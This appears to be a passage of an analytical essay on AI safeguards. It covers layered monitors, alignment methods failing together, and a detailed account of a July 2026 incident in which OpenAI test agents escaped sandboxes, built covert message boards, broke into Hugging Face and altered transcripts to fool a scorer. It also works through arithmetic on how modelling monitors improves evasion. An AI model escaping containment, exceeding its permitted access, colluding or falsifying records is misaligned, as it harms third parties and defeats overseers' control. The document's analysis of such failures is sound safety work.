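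Some barriers never fail at random, so a searcher cannot get past them by repeating the same attempt. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examines symbolic guardrails, which are explicit rules enforced by ordinary code. Without them, agents violated enforceable requirements in 20 to 78 percent of task runs. With them, the code made those violations impossible, however many times an agent tried. But such a rule blocks only the actions it covers. Code that caps each transfer at $1,000 will always stop a $2,000 transfer but always allow two $1,000 transfers, unless the programmer also accounted for split payments.

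### Whether AI safeguards fail together

A common-cause share of 10 percent may be too low when the safeguards are AI models. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five checks on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, including 560 that the checks should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, and the other four were language models that judged each action.

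Two judges each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1 percent, but both missed 5.2 percent, so when one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. Fitting the beta-factor model to these numbers gives a common-cause share of about 46 percent. The rules were weaker than either judge, missing 13.4 percent of dangerous actions, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3 percent, close to what independence predicts. By Yang's measure, a pair of judges was equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and the rules plus a judge were equivalent to about two.

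A safeguard's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other safeguards. When Yang added a cloud computing pack to the rules, their miss rate fell from 13.4 to 10 percent, but the pack caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86 percent of dangerous actions, yet it caught two that one set of three judges had missed.

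Yang could not determine how much of the link between judges came from a shared blind spot and how much came from some actions being hard to judge. Difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 percent of the link, depending on the method. A judge's value also depended on the organization around it. Some judges referred actions to a human reviewer, and changing whether a referral counted as a catch reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

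No one in Yang's experiment was searching for actions that every check would miss. Yang warns that near-independence on such a sample offers no protection against an attacker who searches for those actions. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9 percent of dangerous actions in a collection from outside their usual domain. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested layered safeguards against adaptive search and found that the stack let more through than the separate results for its members suggested.

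Training methods may also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten methods, each with a 10 percent chance of failure, would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, and in one case in ten if their failures always coincided. They examined which of seven conditions could make each of seven alignment methods fail.

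Five of the methods could more or less fit into how companies train models now. Learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer, and learning from AI feedback replaces those people with a model. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering identifies a concept such as honesty in a model's internal state and strengthens or weakens it directly.

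| Condition that could defeat the method | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong deception early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Collusion between AI systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
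| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The remaining condition is that developers may refuse to accept the burden of using a safe method. Dung and Mai think this is a problem mainly for the two methods not in the table, which depart further from current practice.

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five weaknesses, so using all three gives less protection than three independent safeguards would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better because they share only one weakness, which is that good behaviour may not carry over beyond training.

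Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned about how each method works and did not measure its failures, so matching entries mean that two methods could fail in the same condition, not that they usually would. Still, the table shows a kind of common cause that pumps don't have. Early deception could defeat four of the five methods, and the shared cause would then be the model that the methods were supposed to correct.

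### Which barriers to strengthen

The best way for a developer to spend a limited budget on improving barriers depends on whether the threat is random or strategic. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) analysed how a defender should divide a limited resource among several sites. The defender should concentrate the resource on the priority sites where it does the most good if the threat is random, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if an opponent chooses where to strike. Both policies differ from the common practice of dividing the resource proportionally.

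For example, suppose a misbehaving AI agent could damage a company's payment system, customer records or website, causing losses of 100, 60 and 30 respectively if the company does nothing. Each unit of budget spent on protecting a target reduces its loss by 2 for the payment system, 1 for the records and 0.5 for the website. The company has 65 units to spend.

| Plan | Loss in payments | Loss in records | Loss on website | Average loss if harm strikes at random | Loss if an opponent chooses the target |
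|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 60 | 30 | 63 | 100 |
| Best against chance: 50 units to payments, 15 to records | 0 | 45 | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Best against an opponent: 35 to payments, 30 to records | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| In proportion to the undefended losses | 32 | 39 | 25 | 32 | 39 |

If harm strikes at random, the company should spend first on payments, where each unit of budget reduces harm the most. An opponent who knew this would ignore payments and attack the records. Spreading the budget does 5 points worse on average against chance but 15 points better against the opponent, so it becomes the better plan once the opponent accounts for more than a quarter of incidents. The proportional plan does worse than spreading against both chance and the opponent.

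Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum extended this approach to several kinds of defence in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (2012). In a zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticized assigning fixed probabilities to terrorist attacks, because attackers research their options before they choose.

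A record of past incidents helps a developer guard against blind errors, because they will probably recur where they have often happened before. It is less useful against search, because a system may next try a route that no system has used, especially after the developer closes the recorded ones.

The game-theoretic advice doesn't apply directly to workarounds, however. An opponent in a zero-sum game tries to do as much damage as possible, while an agent trying to finish its task will probably take the first route that works. So the developer should consider the easiest route as well as the most damaging one. Giving the agent a harmless, convenient alternative will sometimes protect the customer records better than adding another restriction.

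### Search without an enemy

Many people would object to calling such an agent an adversary. Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026) argue in *Agentic Pressure* that agents often break rules because they have run out of permitted ways to reach their goal. They describe the pressure on the agent as "a property of the agent's decision context", not a psychological state. This pressure rises as the remaining work grows and the remaining time or steps shrink.

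Jiang and colleagues gave models tasks in which the only feasible or efficient solution broke a rule, such as an urgent trip under a ban on air travel. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's rule-following score fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while its goal-completion score rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Asking the model to review its plans before acting seemed to make it better at justifying violations.

The experiment supports their account better than their equations do. The equations assume that a model weighs the pressure to avoid failure against a fixed penalty for breaking a rule, so breaking the rule is always the best choice once the pressure exceeds the penalty. The experiment, however, used models that companies have since replaced several times.

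If Jiang and colleagues are right, the critics should not describe every system that gets round a safeguard as hostile. But the arithmetic above does not depend on why a system persists. A system needs about 400 tries if it varies its attempts, learns which ones work and keeps its progress. Gui's coding agents met most of these conditions when they tried one hiding place after another for a leaked answer.

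Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) illustrates the general point with random numbers. The chance that one number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 is about 0.003 percent. (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006 percent also counts numbers below −4.) If someone draws 100,000 numbers and keeps the largest, the chance that it exceeds 4 is about 96 percent. Garrabrant stresses that any optimization, not only the adversarial kind, makes small probabilities large in this way.

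Strong selection also magnifies small errors in a target. In another of Garrabrant's examples, someone draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the number kept may be near either end. With a huge number of draws, it is almost certainly very close to 1, which is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. Changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes it almost certainly very close to 0 instead. Likewise, a slightly mistaken reward or safety rule that does little harm in a weak system might do a great deal in a strong one.

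Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. Suppose an agent can finish its task only by doing something forbidden, and a monitor catches 99 percent of forbidden actions. If the agent keeps proposing actions until one gets through, it will end up carrying out a forbidden action that the monitor missed, even though the monitor judged nearly all the proposals correctly and the agent never tried to fool it.

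Adversarial Goodhart effects occur when a system with its own aim learns what the monitor measures and shapes its behaviour to fit. Evasion differs from a workaround in the arithmetic because a system that models the monitor can propose actions that are more likely to pass, which raises *p*, and avoid attempts that look suspicious, which lowers *d*. Suppose each blocked try has a 10 percent chance of getting the system stopped. If modelling its overseers raises the system's chance of passing a barrier on each try from 1 to 10 percent, its chance of passing all four before being stopped rises from 0.007 percent to about 8 percent. If modelling them also halves the chance that a blocked try gets it stopped, its chance of passing all four rises to about 23 percent.

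The objection is therefore right that motive matters, although a system can defeat its safeguards without one. Workarounds usually leave a record of blocked attempts, and a developer can make workarounds less common by giving an agent an acceptable way to report that it can't finish a task within the rules. That option would do much less to restrain a system that was hiding its aim, and there would be fewer blocked attempts to alert the developer to the danger.

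## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 under both explanations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. They had been probing OpenAI's own systems for weeks, and OpenAI's staff had seen some of it. Some commentators regard the intrusion as an ordinary failure of management and security, while others consider it the most serious case of misaligned AI so far.

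### From a missing file to a break-in

Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports that appeared on August 26, 2026. OpenAI described its systems and its response in a technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI that may be misaligned.

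The trouble began when agents could not finish their tasks. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to limit what they could reach, but many agents installed software through the same internal package server. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package server, failed, and accidentally left a file there. On May 12, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, using access that OpenAI had given them to turn the server into an improvised message board.

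By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access.

In June, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. On June 26, agents in this evaluation gained administrator access to the package server. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and to agents using the server as a message board, and the on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

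The agents kept their access for another week. Late on July 4 their traffic overwhelmed the server, and on July 5 investigators discovered how thoroughly the agents had compromised it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and started a rebuilt one. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

On July 8, agents found another way onto the internet through the rebuilt server and set up new message boards. Most of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posted them on the main board.

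The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents combined the credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software to take control of its machines. In less than 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator access to several groups of machines. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended those agents' runs, but OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

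When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own role on July 20, after an alert about its internal systems led investigators to Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

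The known harm to Hugging Face's customers was small. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cites the company's finding that the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to cybersecurity benchmarks.

### What OpenAI missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the technical report as an account of signs that the company had missed or failed to act on. Responders knew about the message board on June 27. But OpenAI writes that on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or recognize the significance of the agents' communication. At Babcock & Wilcox, the memo about the relief valve also never reached anyone who acted on it.

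OpenAI therefore repaired the server without addressing why agents had turned to it. Tens of thousands of agents were running, and they still had tasks they could not complete and still shared a server.

Many research workloads also shared one credential for the first server by design. Agents used it to build the first message board and later as a starting point for gaining administrator access. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads after July 5, but the shared server remained a source of common-cause failure. OpenAI relied on the server to keep agents off the internet while still supplying them with software, and nothing in its design hid one agent's activity from another. Agents that learned to misuse the server could get past their isolation from both the internet and each other.

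OpenAI had also deliberately switched off several safeguards. To measure the models' full abilities, it ran ExploitGym without the classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests in its commercial products. The agents also lacked the usual instructions about staying within bounds and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of written reasoning on its internal coding agents, not on research runs like this one.

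OpenAI later tested what some of these safeguards would have done. With the instructions and software it uses for its coding product, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell by more than 99 percent. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

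Those results favour the organizational explanation, but OpenAI calls the first two preliminary, and it ran the tests after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction may also help less when agents share discoveries. If participation had fallen in proportion, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of about 700, but a single agent found the credentials that the others used. Staff did get an early alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue.

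The evaluation had faults. OpenAI found that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever answered correctly. These made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700.

The benchmark's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite the creators' estimate that the intended weakness is useless in about 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. OpenAI could have removed the doubtful tasks or given agents a way to report them, so the 93 percent figure is good evidence that an avoidable mistake set off the search. It doesn't explain why the agents reacted to an impossible task by looking for a way to cheat. Jiang and colleagues' account, in which agents under pressure break more rules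 as permitted routes run out, explains part of that reaction but less of what followed.

### What the models had learned

The agents' conduct had precedents in training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it exactly and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no button for this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time directly and was also rewarded.

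OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from training runs that contributed to the experimental model. Cheating and out-of-bounds probing of the computing environment became more common as training went on. Unauthorized messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, increased sharply.

Some of this resulted from OpenAI's mistakes, because it set tasks that agents could not complete as intended and left flaws they could exploit. The message board is better evidence for the critics of accident theory. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes that this training led to the improvised communication. The models had been rewarded for cooperating in training, and they kept cooperating where nobody wanted them to, much as CoinRun's agent learned to run to the end of the level. Training then rewarded the improvised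 channels as well.

The experimental model had also trained while the first message board was in use. OpenAI erased the board when it replaced the server, but agents running on that model were posting messages again within about a day of the restart. Replacing the server would not have removed anything the model had learned about using it.

The agents also knew they were breaking the rules, since their instructions limited them to the specified weakness. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected the information to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90 percent quickly joined.

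OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 percent of the total. Nearly all the agents on the board at the critical time joined in, but the great majority of agents never reached it. Most of those that did had already started looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task, so their behaviour is a poor guide to the rest. The evidence suggests a tendency that appeared strongly in one unusual setting, which OpenAI's choices created.

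The agents' efforts to mislead the scorer are harder to explain as the result of ordinary accident or pressure. Within hours of founding the main board, agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task. They held back from submitting it because they had read the benchmark's research paper and inferred that a scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks immediately.

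The agents set up large joint projects to fool a scorer they imagined. Some tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones. Others looked for ways to alter the record of their own actions. At least 20 percent of the agents whose transcripts the investigators studied showed clear interest in altering the record. About 7 percent made a transcript show a different command from the one that had run, although every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test.

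A few agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues describe agents with large budgets recruiting others that had little left, and pressing them to keep their promises to run a risky experiment. This does not look like each agent simply trying to maximize its own score. But many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a flag they weren't supposed to have, so they may have felt they had little to lose.

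The investigators also disagree about why the agents went to Hugging Face. According to an early account in Fortune (2026), the agents wanted to steal the answers, and OpenAI's technical report still describes an attempt to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked, since they could already compute the flags. Studying the scorer in order to deceive it would be evasion rather than a workaround like stealing answers, and evasion is the degree of opposition to safeguards that worries the critics most.

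This evasion was limited, however. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated reason for altering transcripts was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers, and notes that they were very open about their deceptions in their written reasoning. But the investigators had to read the altered transcripts too, so the alterations also damaged the evidence available to people.

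### Rival explanations of the same events

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that the models misbehaved, calling the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Its technical report attributes the episode to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. This resembles Perrow's account of accidents, in which several ordinary conditions combine in an unforeseen way.

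The word "rare" is hard to reconcile with some of OpenAI's own findings. The behaviour had been growing during training. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model with different late-stage training found material the earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. In its account, OpenAI also does not explain why the on-call staff thought the June run could safely continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

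Wijk and colleagues could not have filled that gap, because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the scope of their work. Their scope also excluded how effective the safeguards were, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them but supplied about $400,000 in computing credits, and it could remove confidential information from their report. They stated that, apart from noted exceptions, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

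Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught errors in its analysis, thought it too ready to adopt the perspective of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They add in a footnote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

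Independent investigators have described what the agents did in great detail, but most of the public evidence about what OpenAI's managers and engineers did comes from OpenAI. Anyone who judges the cause by the amount of published detail will therefore tend to blame the models.

Cotra, commenting in a personal capacity, went further than the joint report. She had expected the investigation to find that a few agents had escaped separately, and was surprised by the scale, the cooperation and the attempts to alter transcripts. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the incident seemed more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expected agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company within another six months, and worried that later agents would cover their tracks better.

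Her argument rests on the direction of change, which the evidence supports. But nobody has a scale for the distance between cheating on a test and taking over a company, so "half of the way" can't be measured. Her scenario also requires the company to overlook the hidden agents for a long time. The events of June make that believable because of what OpenAI's staff did with an alert, so her forecast depends on the organizational explanation as well.

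Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reject the language of misalignment altogether in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, published through Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They prefer "AI model hazards", meaning conventional safeguard failures for which a company can be held responsible. They count 64 days from May 26, when an internal team first saw forbidden activity, to July 29, when OpenAI found and shut down a last active version of the model. They fear that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour will end up building the company's legal defence.

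Nguyen and colleagues' chronology is persuasive about OpenAI's conduct, but it overstates what staff could have seen on June 27. It gives that date for the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages that Wijk and colleagues counted on a board that began on July 8. Their broader claim, that a model's outputs simply result from human processes and decisions, is too general to settle the matter, because it is true of every machine people build. It does not explain why agents that had the correct answers attacked another company to deceive a scorer that did not exist, or help anyone predict which other models would do the same.

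Other writers who blame governance have the same difficulty. The social scientist Hannes Cools, quoted in Governance Intelligence, said that switching off safeguards was "a human decision" and that the AI had followed instructions. He is right about the safeguards, but the agents were told to use only one weakness, and they organized a large effort to hide that they had disobeyed. According to Cahoon and Sparacino (2026) in *AI Governance*, the law professor David Hoffman also sees a governance failure and calls for outside oversight of frontier AI testing. That could be good advice even if misalignment was the cause.

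Kapoor and Narayanan tried to combine the two explanations in a September 2026 essay on their site, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish alignment, which changes the model, from control, which restrains it from outside. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the intrusion and that OpenAI did not use them. They also reject the view, common among security practitioners, that 30-year-old methods are enough to control AI agents. They argue that the methods will have to improve as agents do, and they think extra spending on control will do more good than extra spending on alignment.

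They also admitted that their 2025 essay had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This concession matters because their earlier answer to the critics relied on organizations adopting risky technology slowly and carefully, but OpenAI's agents did their damage before any customer had adopted the experimental model.

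Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort that the "rogue" agents were discovered while still far from causing serious harm and were "incompetent at hiding their traces". The transcripts are weaker evidence of incompetence than they seem. The agents were trying to deceive a scorer and made little effort to hide from people, so we can infer little about how well they would have hidden if they had tried. Kapoor and Narayanan also show how the intrusion could have been stopped without explaining why the models were inclined to attempt it, though their argument may not require that explanation.

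### Was it a normal accident?

Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* applies Perrow's phrase to the intrusion and compares it with the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program meant only to measure the size of the network. A bug made it spread far too fast, and within hours it had infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. A scattered group of administrators improvised a defence, and the incident led to the first permanent team for responding to computer emergencies. The essay argues that people should expect such incidents as technology grows more complicated, and even welcome them for what they teach.

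The intrusion has several features of a normal accident in Perrow's sense. Impossible tasks, a shared package server, unusually persistent agents and exposed credentials at another company were each manageable alone, but together they produced an intrusion that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had anticipated in its procedures.

Perrow excluded from his theory disasters in which managers had made large, avoidable mistakes, and restarting the evaluations two days after discovering an administrator-level compromise may well have been such a mistake. The system also wasn't tightly coupled during the weeks that mattered most. Staff could have stopped the evaluation on June 27 without endangering anything, and OpenAI took the server offline on July 5 with no reported harm except some delay. Coupling became tight only on July 11, when agents spread through Hugging Face within hours, and by then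 the staff who might have intervened didn't know what was happening.

The comparison with the worm also leaves out the agents' ability to find new routes, which matters most to the critics. Morris's program could spread only in the ways he had written into it, but when OpenAI closed the agents' route to the internet, they found another. OpenAI had based its repairs of July 5 and 6 on what agents had already done. The message board made the agents' search more efficient, because an agent that found a way past one barrier could share it with hundreds of others, and the group kept its progress when one agent's run ended.

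Before July, some AI security experts thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to bring about regulation, according to Fortune (2026). The neglected warnings make the parallel closer than those experts may have intended. However, the operators at Three Mile Island did not face equipment that searched for ways around their controls, as a misaligned AI might.

Both explanations identify a necessary condition for the intrusion. OpenAI could have prevented it by stopping the run in June or giving the agents no path to the internet, and the agents could have prevented it by reporting their tasks as impossible and stopping. The argument is partly about which condition people should change and who should pay for the damage. Nguyen and colleagues are writing for investigators who must assign responsibility, and for whom a company's decisions matter more than a model's tendencies. An engineer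 deciding whether to trust the next model also has to consider those tendencies.

### Other incidents and later findings

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy institute IAPS, points out that Anthropic's Claude had broken out of a sandbox in an earlier test because a simulated user explicitly told it to, and that it did not go on to attack anyone else. Claude did only roughly what the user requested, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped without being asked and went on to attack another company. IAPS treats the intrusion as a warning about both alignment and control.

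More incidents came to light in the autumn. Kapoor and Narayanan mention OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. By November, Nguyen and colleagues had counted at least a dozen further cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI. They also listed inquiries into the July intrusion by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states.

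California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to International Business Times UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. The outlet notes that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the intrusion completely foreseeable and blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened safeguards throughout its research environment. No court has yet tested the allegations.

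If the figure of 80 is accurate, it weakens OpenAI's description of the July intrusion as an outlier. It doesn't by itself favour either explanation, since a careless company and a badly trained model would both produce repeated incidents. The best evidence would come from comparing how often different models misbehave under the same controls, and how often the same model misbehaves under different controls. OpenAI's experiment with production instructions is a start on the second comparison, but outsiders have not repeated it.

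Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) discusses their connection with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not punish them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they had warned that new model designs might make AI systems harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Nguyen and colleagues call the dismissals telling, but the dismissals are weak evidence about the intrusion itself because they came more than two months later and the two sides disagree about the reasons.

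An episode on September 20 bears more directly on the two explanations, because by then OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its defences. California alleges that an agent running on another internal research model escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but no automatic system stopped the run, which continued for about two hours until human reviewers intervened. In its August plan, OpenAI had said that staff who received a severe alert should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If the allegation is correct, the agent got past the new barriers, and OpenAI had become much better at detecting such behaviour than at stopping it.

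## What accident theory still explains about AI developers

OpenAI's staff trained the models that attacked Hugging Face, set their tasks, chose which safeguards to leave on and decided what to do about the first alerts. A defender of accident theory can therefore accept the critics' points about training, opacity and search, and still argue that a misaligned model does harm only after an organization has built it, tested it and trusted it with a task. For half a century, researchers have studied how organizations fail at such jobs, and their findings ought to apply to AI companies too.

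### Drift inside AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) that AI companies are prone to drift towards failure however capable their systems become. They think a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift, because people come to accept growing risk through the procedures themselves, as Vaughan found at NASA. They draw four mechanisms from three disasters and see all four at work in AI companies now. In one of these, structural secrecy, specialization and reporting lines keep safety information from the people who could act on it, even when nobody is hiding anything.

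| Mechanism | Historical case | Claimed parallel in AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger: after repeated delays, engineers had to prove a launch unsafe to stop it | Commercial and national rivalry puts the burden of proof on people who urge caution |
| False assurance from past success | Challenger: each safe return made the next flight easier to approve | Good test scores and uneventful releases pass for evidence that the next model is safe |
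| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island: operators handled anomalies informally and seldom reported them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing 737 MAX: the regulator relied on Boeing's own staff | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

The 737 MAX is the most recent of these cases. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing modified its existing 737 rather than design a new aircraft, which would have been slower and more expensive. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down in rare situations. During development, Boeing gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. When the sensor gave false readings on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the software pushed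 the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not override it before the planes crashed. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns.

The evidence for the parallels in AI is uneven. The claim about oversight is the easiest to check, because companies publish their policies for holding back a model, and they run the tests and judge the results themselves. The claim about secrecy rests largely on researchers who resigned and complained in public, such as Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Their accounts matter, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a company's staff. On false assurance, Barkett and colleagues describe no specific meeting or document in which a company treated an uneventful release as a reason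 to approve the next one, whereas Vaughan had years of signed justifications for flying with damaged seals.

The historical cases have a different weakness. All three ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often companies under the same pressures avoid one, just as the high-reliability school could not learn much about failure from organizations with good records. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered. But the review collected studies that applied Vaughan's idea, so it was likely to find those dynamics.

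Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence of drift. They write that "consistency is not proof", since resignations and revised safety policies would also be expected at companies that are learning. They propose that a learning company's policies should change when it gets new safety information, while a drifting company's should loosen when competitors make a move. Researchers could test this on the published versions of the policies, but leading companies release models so often that almost any revision will come shortly after a rival's launch.

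The months before the Hugging Face intrusion may be the best available case. OpenAI's staff saw agents break rules in May and again in June, and the on-call team let the June run continue. If the team had seen such behaviour often and stopped worrying about it, that would be normalization of deviance. If it misjudged one alert because it didn't know what colleagues had seen, structural secrecy would be the better explanation. OpenAI has not published the team's reasons, so outsiders can't yet tell which explanation fits better.

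Barkett and colleagues recommend that a company release a model in stages, with positive evidence of safety before each stage, and give the power to halt a release to people who don't answer to those pushing for it. Requiring that evidence would reverse the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers faced. These measures would help less with a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test, since an independent safety team would see the same misleading results as everyone else.

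### Accidents without a broken part

The engineer Nancy Leveson offers a broader theory that doesn't depend on a long period of drift. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she sought an account of accidents that went beyond assigning blame and helped engineers learn about every factor, including organizational ones. She called it STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

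In STAMP, safety means keeping a system's behaviour within constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, its picture of the current state of the process. Accidents happen when this loop fails to enforce the constraints. At Three Mile Island, the operators' process model was wrong because the misleading indicator led them to think an open valve was closed.

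A loop can fail even if every part works. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a stray signal. The software engineers had been told that such a signal meant the spacecraft had landed, so the software switched off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but their designers had not considered how one would affect the other.

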